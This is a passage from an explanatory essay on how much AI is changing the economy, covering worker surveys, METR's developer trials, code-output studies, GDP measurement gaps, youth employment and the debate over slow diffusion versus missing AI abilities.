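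Both surveys are weighted by employees, so firm size can't explain why the Census survey gives 32 percent and the other gives 78. The respondents in the second survey are senior executives, and Allen suggests that they may know more about AI use at their firms or may feel pressure to report it. People answering the Census survey may also assume that the question covers only substantial use. The 78 percent figure is best read as an upper bound on the share of people who work at firms with access to AI.

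### How much of the work AI does

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, estimated from the number who pay and their share of the total. This count treats someone who asks it for one recipe the same as someone who works with it all day. The estimate that 55 percent of American workers have used AI on the job has the same problem. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that only 24 percent of those users had used it every day in the previous week and 30 percent had not used it at all, so daily users made up about 13 percent of the workforce.

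Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey that asked 1,106 employed adults how much of the work AI performs in ten common office tasks. Among people who design software or computer systems, 57 percent used AI for that task, but only 10 percent handed over all or nearly all of it. Maintaining records had the lowest rate of use, at 25 percent. For every task except software design, the share handing over most or all of the work was below 7 percent.

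Workers reported saving time on 37 percent of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53 percent of those where it did most or all. This doesn't prove that giving AI more of a task saves more time, since people may hand over more of the tasks that AI already does well. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, and workers may have done some of these more thoroughly.

Firms also tend to use AI narrowly. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Mathematicians also use AI more than they rely on it, although their use has grown much faster. Epoch AI found that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, but only 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

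The Census household survey allows a rough estimate of the total time AI saves. Among workers who had used AI in the previous week, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour, 31 percent one to two hours, 15 percent three to four hours and 15 percent more than four. Another 10 percent saved no time, and 3 percent lost time. Assuming the midpoint of each band, six hours for the top one and an hour lost for the last group, the average saving was about two hours. These users made up about 38.5 percent of all workers, so the average across the workforce was about 46 minutes per worker, or 2 percent of a 38-hour week.

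That figure is only as good as people's sense of how long their work would have taken without AI, which can be badly wrong.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 to directly measure the time saved by using AI. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

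Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had believed that AI made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average, so a survey of them would have shown a substantial speedup.

The trial tested early-2025 tools on developers who knew their code unusually well, so it was not good evidence about programmers in general. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together attempted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and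 estimated an overall speedup of 6 percent, rising to 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot.

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

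Withholding a single task can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Together they take 36 hours without AI and 18 with it, so AI halves the time. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial compares 16 hours with 16 and finds no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made them choosier.

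In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their speed and the value of what they produced. The median answer was a threefold change in speed but only a 1.4 to 2 times change in value, depending on the wording of the question. The two can differ because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, even when those tasks have little value. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that hardly matters in an hour instead of a week. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in its earlier trial had been.

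### Twice as many pull requests

Company records don't rely on workers' memories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The officer measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes accepted into a project's shared code.

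The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this rise was due to AI, since other things at the company changed too. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent at first and kept growing as people used the tools more. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

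Even that number is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, gave gains of about 14 and 18 percent, but neither was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose how heavily to use AI, and busy or ambitious ones may have used it more.

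A target like this gives people a reason to split one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that they mostly did not. But AI often writes more code than a job needs, so longer pull requests are weak evidence that people accomplished more. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. A company whose billing software has grown over a decade should probably expect a gain closer to 12 percent.

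The extra code also needed reviewing. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The company shifted more of the reviewing to software, and the share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89 percent before the change to 68 percent by the end. More of the human reviewers also approved without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but code that works now and is hard to maintain in two years would not show up in that figure.

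### Where the extra code goes

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains beyond this stage, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier, then compared the two over the following months. The table shows output after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been without AI.

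| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 |

The 2.8 for commits is the 180 percent increase that news reports usually quote. It combines three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The figure for releases covers only the first two, because agents that work alone cannot publish a release. With only those two generations counted, commits rose by about 145 percent and releases by 30 percent, so most of the gain in commits still did not carry through to releases.

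The cause, according to Demirer and colleagues, is that people still do the later stages. Suppose a release needs ten hours of coding and ten of reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. If AI cuts the coding to two hours, the developer writes code five times as fast, but the release takes 12 hours instead of 20, so output rises by two thirds. Even instant coding could only double output. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises moving people from writing code to the stages that now delay releases.

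The gap between code and releases may be smaller than it looks. Releases rose gradually after adoption, as one would expect if software takes months to finish, and the estimates stop at 30 weeks, so some of the gap could close later. AI may also write more lines for the same result, which would inflate the apparent gain in code.

Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Releases of new apps rose in most of them after mid-2025, sharply on Apple's store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and more of them failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may have limited time to discover and try them. These figures exclude software that companies build for their own staff, so they would not reflect any gains there.

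An earlier study found the same kind of loss with weaker tools. Daniotti and three colleagues (2025) estimated that AI was writing 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but raising programmers' quarterly contributions by only 3.6 percent. The share of code written by AI describes how staff write code, and a company where that share is a third may be producing hardly any more than before.

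### From saved hours to national productivity

Economists add up such savings with a simple approximation, which holds as long as the changes are small:

gain in productivity ≈ s × c

where s is the share of the economy's work that AI affects, measured by its value, and c is the average cost saving on that work. If AI makes a tenth of the economy's work 20 percent cheaper, the same resources produce about 2 percent more.

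The best-known use of this formula is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, from 2024. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of work. A study of computer vision suggested that firms would find it worthwhile in 23 percent of those cases within ten years, which gave an s of 4.6 percent. Two early experiments, with writing and with customer support, pointed to a labour saving of about 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so c came to 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives

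0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over the whole decade, less than a tenth of a point a year.

The arithmetic was sound, but the inputs came from chatbots that could not carry out a task on their own. The Census household survey provides newer inputs. It found that 38.5 percent of workers had used AI in the previous week. Those workers saved about 5 percent of their hours, which is a little under 3 percent of total costs.

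| Inputs | Share of work affected (s) | Average cost saving (c) | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's forecast for ten years | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| All of the work he thought AI could affect | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Workers' own reports, March 2026 | 38.5% | 2.8% | 1.1% |

By workers' own reports, AI had already saved more by March 2026 than Acemoglu expected in a decade, through small savings spread over far more people than he had assumed. The 1.1 percent is the total since AI tools came into use. Over a little more than three years, it would amount to about a third of a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity statistics.

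The estimate could also be much too high. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their time savings by 40 percentage points, so a reported saving of 5 percent could easily be no saving. National output rises only if people use the time they save to produce more. A clerk who finishes the invoices an hour early and goes home is better off, but the company has processed the same number of invoices.

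The choice of output measure matters as much as the survey. Writing 2.8 times as many commits in the same hours cuts the labour cost of a commit by 64 percent, while publishing 1.3 times as many releases cuts the labour cost of a release by 23 percent. If software development were 2 percent of the economy and labour its only cost, the same tools would add 1.3 percent to national productivity if output were counted in commits, but less than 0.5 percent if it were counted in releases. Releases are closer to what customers receive, so estimates based on commits or lines of code deserve suspicion.

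The formula also shows how far current savings are from a transformed economy. The definition by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal requires productivity to grow at three to five times its historical average. If that average is 1 percent a year, AI has to add at least two percentage points to annual growth. AI could do this by making another tenth of the economy's work 20 percent cheaper each year, as long as suitable work didn't run out.

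For changes that large, simple multiplication is unreliable. Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily AI's output can replace human effort in the next stage of software production, and found an elasticity of 0.25. In the economy-wide model described at the start, making a tenth of all tasks free raised output by 23 percent with σ at 0.5, but would raise it by 15 percent with σ at 0.25. An estimate from software may not apply to the whole economy, but it suggests that bottlenecks could limit output more than that model assumes. However, neither calculation includes new products or discoveries that AI might speed up, and much of the optimism about AI rests on those.

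### What GDP leaves out

Even a real gain might not appear in gross domestic product, which counts the market value of what a country produces. Imports are the problem most often mentioned. When an American company buys $50,000 of foreign-made servers, statisticians add $50,000 to investment and subtract $50,000 of imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explains that this makes the AI boom look smaller in the growth figures than in company accounts. The subtraction itself is correct, because the servers were not made in the United States.

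But someone in the United States may have designed the chips in them. In an example from Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), Nvidia pays a contractor in Taiwan $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker then sells it, inside a server, to an American data centre for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value through its design work in the United States. But because the chip was made and sold abroad and nobody paid separately for the design, the official accounts record the $50,000 import and no export from Nvidia, and so count the American contribution as zero.

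This problem mostly doesn't affect Apple's phones. Apple adds its markup after the phones enter the country, so the import figure includes only what Apple paid the manufacturer.

Epoch AI found that the past year's figures missed roughly 0.3 percentage points of US growth, a noticeable amount when the latest quarterly rate was 1.5 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, confirmed that it does not record these sales as exports. If Nvidia's profits kept growing at the same exponential rate, the gap would approach two points a year by the end of 2028, though that growth may be hard to sustain for a company already so big. The missing value comes from selling AI hardware, so correcting the error would not show that the companies using the chips had become more productive.

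Goldman Sachs found a similar gap in 2025 using a different method. According to Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*, the bank estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the US economy and that official figures included $45 billion of this. Fortune (2025) explains that the bank's analysts focused on chips as components, which count toward GDP only when somebody sells the finished product.

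National output statistics can also omit improvements in quality. If the model behind a $20-a-month subscription gets much better but the price stays the same, spending does not change. Statisticians could treat the improvement as a fall in price, but they would need to decide how much better the service had become. McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, reports an attempt to make this adjustment for the whole AI sector. The resulting estimates are about $250 billion for US AI output in 2025 and roughly 2,600 percent a year for its quality-adjusted growth.

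The second number is too large to take as growth in economic value. If a sector that made up 0.5 percent of the economy grew by 2,600 percent, it would add 13 percentage points to national growth that year by simple weighting. The index seems to measure how much computing and model ability the sector supplies. Customers value the ten-millionth processed invoice much less than the first, so the value they gain grows far more slowly than the index.

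A third omission is the value people get from free use. If someone asks a free chatbot for tax advice instead of paying an accountant $50, GDP falls by $50, even though that person is no worse off if the advice is right. Economists call this kind of benefit consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up these tools for a month. Multiplying the average answer, $98, by 82 million users and 12 months gives about $97 billion for 2024, many times what Americans were paying for the tools.

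People are not very good at answering such questions. When METR asked technical workers how much pay they would give up to keep AI for a month, the median was 29 percent of their salary, but some named more than they earned. The $97 billion is therefore a rough figure. It also can't be added to GDP, because GDP leaves out consumer surplus from all products. Still, it shows that an economy can benefit considerably from AI while the official growth rate barely changes.

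These gaps are relevant to a test proposed by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In an interview with Patel in February 2025, he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as benchmark hacking and said the real test would be the world economy growing at 10 percent a year. No developer can train a model to pass that test, and it measures something people care about. At 10 percent growth, errors of a few tenths of a point would not change the result.

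At today's growth rates, though, they matter a great deal, and the test gives almost no indication of whether AI is a tenth or half of the way there. Building data centres also raises GDP before anyone has done useful work with them. Like the productivity threshold, Nadella's test could confirm a transformation only after it had happened.

### Jobs

Employment data could show effects of AI that output statistics miss, because a firm can replace workers with AI without producing more. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 2 percent of firms said that AI had reduced their employment, and two thirds of AI users said they used it only to help people with their tasks. Firms that used AI in more business functions were more likely to report cuts.

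The clearest sign of trouble is in the employment of young workers. In August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. It found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. One explanation is that AI can supply graduates' textbook knowledge but not older workers' experience.

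Other possible explanations for the decline include the steep rise in interest rates in 2022, overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and a change in US tax law that made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for shocks that affect a whole firm, which weakens these explanations but doesn't rule them out, because a company under pressure often stops hiring beginners first. The timing also casts doubt on AI as the main cause. The decline began in late 2022, a few months before the release of GPT-4, and even GPT-4 had a time horizon of only about four minutes on software tasks.

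As AI tools have improved, it has become more plausible that they are reducing the hiring of junior workers. In Epoch AI's July 2026 survey, 20 percent of workers said that AI now did at least one task they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor, and juniors often get that kind of work. This is compatible with the 2 percent of firms reporting job losses, because a company that doesn't replace a departing trainee may not count that as a job loss.

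## Slow diffusion or missing ability

High test scores can coexist with small economic effects for two main reasons. Firms may be slow to use what AI can already do, because adopting any new technology takes time. Or AI systems may lack abilities that most jobs need and most benchmarks don't test. Both could be true, but which matters more affects what to expect next. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, AI's economic effects would keep growing for years even if the models stopped improving.

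The two explanations predict different things in situations that people can at least partly observe.

| Situation | If slow diffusion is the main obstacle | If missing ability is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A firm adopts AI early and uses it everywhere | Its gains are large | Its gains are modest |
| A small business needs nobody's approval to use AI | It hands whole jobs to AI | It keeps hiring people for those jobs |
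| Developers release no better models for two years | Revenue keeps growing strongly | Growth soon levels off |
| Models gain an important new skill | Revenue rises slowly, over years | Revenue jumps within months |

### Patel's argument from hiring

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismissed slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse for not admitting what the models can't do. He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. An AI system with a human worker's abilities would be much easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and absorb what other copies had learned, and the employer could start more copies of one that had worked well.

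Firms should therefore put such a system to work faster than they put people to work. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would gladly pay AI developers trillions. Patel put the developers' actual revenue at about one ten-thousandth of that. He concluded that the models are nowhere near as capable as knowledge workers.

Patel thinks the main ability AI models lack is learning on the job, or continual learning, which he had already called a huge bottleneck in June 2025. His example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses what makes people valuable, which is that they can pick up a new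 task after a few corrections. Each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, the next small task will be different again, and building a training programme for every one would cost too much.

Patel also cites developers' spending on exercises for particular programs, and he later raised the same point with Amodei about Slack. One objection is that teaching a common tool once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for tools such as browsers, but says that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company. Sutskever's doubts about how well models generalise also support Patel's conclusion.

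### Skilled immigrants

Patel supports the hiring comparison with a passage from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and argues that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he defines AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do on their own, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. He says no such system exists yet.

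Byrnes uses the comparison with skilled immigrants to predict how fast a future system would spread. Patel argues that because current systems have not spread as skilled immigrants do, they must lack abilities that skilled immigrants have. This reasoning is sound, but it rules out only the claim that AGI already exists and is just waiting to be adopted, which few people make. It doesn't show how much slow adoption is holding back the weaker systems that do exist.

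A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site similarly objected that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is very useful by many accounts but would be useless as an autonomous employee, and that slow diffusion is a reasonable explanation for agents of that kind. The reader added that Claude Code took serious engineering, and that without the tool Patel might have concluded that the underlying models were no good for programming. Similar tools for other occupations may not have been built yet.

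The comparison also makes immigration sound easier than it is. A doctor who moves abroad may be able to treat patients on arrival and still spend years requalifying. One reader, commenting on the 2024 essay *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, doubted that typical immigrants integrate much within months. An immigrant who soon runs an important desk at a large bank is a rare exception.

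### Moving the goalposts

People who expect rapid progress often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, since AI keeps passing tests that were once supposed to require real intelligence. Patel admits that the complaint is often fair, but defends some of the changes in standards. If someone had shown him Gemini 3, a Google model from 2025, in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Since it couldn't, he thinks the rational response is to accept that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised.

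*35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* makes the same case for revising one's definitions. It argues that progress in AI teaches people as much about the question of machine intelligence as about the answer. Its example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said at the launch of GPT-5 that AGI would arrive when AI had continuous learning. The author had never heard him mention that gap.

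This is a reasonable way to learn from surprises, but Patel's version isn't separate evidence of missing ability. He says his old definition must have been too narrow because AI companies aren't earning trillions of dollars. That follows only if a capable system would earn trillions quickly, which is what the two sides disagree about. To his credit, he gives others a standard to hold him to by defining AGI as the ability to completely automate 95 percent of knowledge work jobs, which he expects within a decade or two.

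### Amodei's two exponentials

Amodei answered Patel in February 2026, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. He described a fast exponential in the models' ability, followed by another in the spread of that ability through the economy. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly.

His best evidence is how Claude Code spreads. A single developer can start using it almost at once. A large company has to complete legal, security and compliance reviews, persuade its leaders to spend perhaps $50 million, and plan a rollout to 3,000 developers. Start-ups therefore adopt it many months earlier than large firms. Both get the same product, so differences in the model's ability can't explain the delay.

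Amodei's example is good, but he gave no figures, and his company sells Claude Code. Start-ups also tend to have newer code, where He et al. found much larger gains from AI. Some large firms may be slow to adopt Claude Code because it helps them less.

Adoption faces almost no obstacles in Patel's own small business, where he has tried for years to use language models for text-only tasks such as finding the best clips in a transcript. He needs nobody's permission to use them. He said the models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job and he can't help them improve as he would an employee, so he still hires people. This is one business, described by an owner with strong views, but the Remote Labor Index gives similar evidence on a larger scale. Its projects go straight to the AI, with no company to persuade, and the best system still failed most of them.

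Anthropic should be close to a best case for adoption. Amodei said that some of its engineers no longer write any code, yet he put the total speed-up from coding models at only about 15 to 20 percent. By the predictions in the table, such a small gain at a company so willing to use the models suggests that something other than slow adoption was limiting it, possibly missing ability or the stages of the work that people still do. But the speed-up had been about 5 percent six months earlier, so it was growing quickly, which is consistent with Amodei's account.

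The two also disagree about how much learning on the job matters. Amodei says the lack of it is not what holds coding agents back. Patel suggests that coding is unusual because the code records so much of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei takes this to mean that an agent can read the code into its context, the text a model can use at one time, and pick up what might take a new engineer six months to learn. The context can hold about a million tokens, which Amodei compares to days or weeks of human reading. He thinks that learning in context and broad training could bring in trillions of dollars without another breakthrough. He also sees a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. Patel expects learning at a human level to take another five to ten years.

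Amodei thought that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a "country of geniuses in a data center" after one or two years, or possibly five, and his spending plans reflect this uncertainty. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports his warning that buying $1 trillion of computing for 2027 would bankrupt Anthropic if its revenue reached only $800 billion. He warned of the same outcome if the geniuses themselves arrived in 2028 instead of 2027, so his caution hedges against slow progress in ability as much as against slow diffusion.

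### Factories, computers and the J-curve

Several useful inventions took decades to change the economy, but not all for the same reason. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712. *Big tech transitions are slow* recounts that factories took more than fifty years to adopt steam engines widely, and that steamships and locomotives took about a hundred. Much of this delay came from missing ability. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not machines that had to turn, and it was heavy and burned a lot of coal.

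Electric motors are a better example of slow diffusion. According to The Dispatch, electricity started in the 1890s and overtook steam power around 1920. *Big tech transitions are slow* estimates that the motor took about fifty years after its invention in the late 1800s to transform factory production. An old factory drove all its machines from one central shaft, so replacing the steam engine with a single large motor changed little. The large gains came only when owners redesigned the whole factory, giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the floor to suit the flow of materials.

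Computers are a mixed case of slow diffusion and missing ability. The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) applies Solow's 1987 remark about computers and productivity to AI when discussing a survey of firms in four countries. By the time productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, firms had spent years reorganising their work, but computers had also become much more powerful and many more of them were connected to one another. The length of the delay is not enough to determine how much each change contributed.

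The productivity J-curve explains how reorganisation can make an economy look worse before it looks better. Suppose a company has 100 clerks, who each process 1,000 invoices a month. It buys an AI system and assigns ten clerks to spend a year writing down unwritten rules and testing the system. The other 90 process 90,000 invoices a month, so measured output per clerk falls from 1,000 to 900. The next year, all 100 clerks use the system and process 120,000 a month. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the real improvement over the old method is 20 percent. The statistics leave out the procedures that the ten clerks developed in the first year, and so overstate the growth in the second.

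During the first year, a company whose AI project will fail has the same productivity figures as one whose project will succeed, so flat or falling productivity is not evidence for the J-curve. Better evidence would be firms that reorganised early and then became more productive than similar firms that had not.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the historical pattern to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their argument that each step of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, and that people will adopt AI as slowly as other technologies. On this view, the two explanations are connected because slow diffusion delays the experience developers need to build missing abilities.

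Second Thoughts notes a possible exception for skills such as programming, which developers can improve in the laboratory. Events in 2026 seem to support this. Anthropic earned most of its third-quarter revenue from models less than six months old, so it hadn't waited for most of the economy to adopt the previous ones. But much of the new spending was on coding, so the argument may still hold for work that is harder to practise in a laboratory.

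### A technology that can install itself

A reader of *Big tech transitions are slow* pointed out that fitting a new technology into a business takes a certain number of hours of skilled engineering. People had to redesign factories for electric motors, and only so many engineers knew how. If AI could do this engineering itself, which a motor couldn't, the work might take months instead of decades.

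Another reader, who runs the website Gwern.net, distinguished AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one. Artists may take decades to learn everything a new drawing program can do, but a customer can replace the artist overnight. The reader had been asking artists about decorative capital letters for the site's essays, expecting to spend thousands of dollars and wait months, but stopped the search the night image generators became good enough.

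The capital letters are an easy case because a poor letter does no harm and nobody else has to approve it. If a company replaces the people who maintain its billing software with an AI system, somebody still has to grant the system access to customer records and answer for its mistakes. Amodei gave a similar example, in which an old program that checks code before release has to be rewritten before an AI agent can do its job. He said the model can rewrite the program, but a person has to tell it to, which takes time. The comparison with electricity should therefore become less useful as AI takes over more of its own installation, although firms may still require approvals even when the technical work takes minutes.

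### Errors that look like slow adoption

Unreliability is a missing ability that is easy to mistake for slow diffusion. In a discussion at Brookings (2026), the researcher Neil Thompson said that about 5 percent of GPT-5's answers contained mistakes. In 3 to 7 percent of cases, AI summaries included information that wasn't in the original document. A job with 20 steps, each with an independent 5 percent chance of error, would be free of errors only 36 percent of the time.

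A careful company would respond by adding reviews, limiting the system to low-risk work and delaying a wider launch. To outsiders, the company would look slow. A better model might remove the need for most of those precautions, and adoption would then speed up without any change in the company's attitude.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* looks at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts that at the end of 2026, AI's 50 percent time horizon on such tasks will be years to decades, while its 90 percent horizon will be more like hours or days. A firm that can easily test the results could make use of the longer horizon, and so get much more from the same model than a firm that has to trust the results without checking.

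### Erdil and Besiroglu's longer timelines

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with Patel, an investor in their company, Erdil guessed that around 2045 AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does. Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier. They too think important abilities are missing, and offer a rough way to count them.

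Besiroglu noted that over a decade AI had gained a major ability about every three years, starting with complex games, then language, then reasoning and mathematics. Developers had increased training compute by nine or ten orders of magnitude in that time, or about three for each new ability. He thought three or four more might be possible before the cost took up a sizable share of world output. At the same rate, that would be enough for roughly one more ability, but he listed several that might be missing, including staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as well as people do.

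The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a major ability. Patel objected that reasoning had seemed very hard but then took little extra computing. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looked easy only because developers had already spent years building what it required, and that acting independently might look just as easy in hindsight.

They also think people underestimate how much jobs involve. Booking flights is a small part of a travel agent's work, so automating it wouldn't automate the job. They discount contest results for the same reason. Among people, skill at competitive programming usually comes with the many ordinary abilities that make a good engineer, but an AI system can have the contest skill without the others. At the time of the interview, Besiroglu thought o3-mini was perhaps the best model at contest problems but not the best at helping people write code.

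Later results have weakened some of their evidence. Erdil said that no reasoning model had ever produced a mathematical idea of even slight interest to a mathematician. A year later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. METR's November 2026 results suggest that models can also stay on course for much longer than in 2025, at least in software. Other evidence has held up better. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI could finish an unfamiliar video game without guides to learn from. Epoch AI's trials with Earthborne Rangers come close to this test, but they have not shown that models improve with practice.

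Besiroglu also said that OpenAI earning $500 billion in revenue would change his mind, but $100 billion would not change it much, because people pay a great deal for many things that don't transform the world. Erdil added that people pay trillions of dollars for oil. OpenAI's revenue run rate in November 2026 was about $50 billion.

### Four orders of magnitude, or three

Patel's claim about revenue is easy to check. The gap in orders of magnitude is

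gap = log₁₀(W / R)

where W is what knowledge workers earn in a year and R is the developers' yearly revenue. Patel gave W only as tens of trillions of dollars, so the table tries three values. The highest is the figure he used with Amodei for all human wages. R is the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Yearly wages | At $30 billion (start of 2026) | At $105 billion (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
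| $10 trillion | 2.5 orders of magnitude | 2.0 |
| $30 trillion | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| $50 trillion | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Wages of $30 trillion were 1,000 times revenue when Patel wrote, and 286 times revenue eight months later. A gap of four orders of magnitude would have required wages of $300 trillion, nearly three times the size of the world economy. Patel therefore overstated the gap about tenfold, though a 1,000-fold gap still needs explaining.

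Slow diffusion could explain part of the 286-fold gap. If revenue grows tenfold a year and trails ability by six months, it will be about a third of what current ability would eventually earn. Six months is roughly the kind of delay Amodei described between start-ups and large firms. To explain the whole gap, the delay would have to be about two and a half years, and the models of August 2026 would have to be capable of all knowledge work. The Remote Labor Index makes such capability very hard to believe, and Amodei did not claim anything like it; he told Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI."

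Wages are also a questionable standard for judging AI revenue. Pascual Restrepo, an economist who advises Anthropic, models a long-run economy in which AGI can do all the work that matters. In his model, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce human work. If AI did all of today's knowledge work for a hundredth of its present price, developers would earn $300 billion a year from it, about three times their August run rate. Customers would probably buy far more work at that price, so revenue would be higher, but it needn't approach the $30 trillion that work costs today.

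This weakens Patel's calculation more than his conclusion. If AI were doing most knowledge work at very low prices, employers would need far fewer people for the same work, but only 2 percent of American firms said that AI had reduced their employment. Employment is a better test here than revenue because low prices would hold down AI revenue but would not hide job losses.

### Where the growth of 2026 came from

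Revenue growing three and a half times in eight months looks more like the effect of a new ability than of slow diffusion. Anthropic's run rate went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April and $47 billion soon after. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) links the rise to coding agents that really work. Firms can't have changed how they buy software so much in a few months, but the agents had become noticeably better.

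Adoption figures suggest the same thing. Between the end of 2025 and July 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 percent, an increase of a little over a fifth. If the number of customers worldwide grew at that rate, average spending per customer nearly tripled. This calculation is rough, since the revenue is worldwide and includes consumers, but new customers probably account for a small part of the growth.

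Higher spending per customer is not all due to better models. If a bank tries Claude Code with ten developers and then gives it to 3,000, its spending rises through diffusion within the bank, but the survey still counts one firm. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because more people would start using the existing ones. Most likely, better agents opened up a new use in 2026, and firms then spread it among their programmers unusually fast. Coding suited both steps because programmers can test the results and often choose their own tools.

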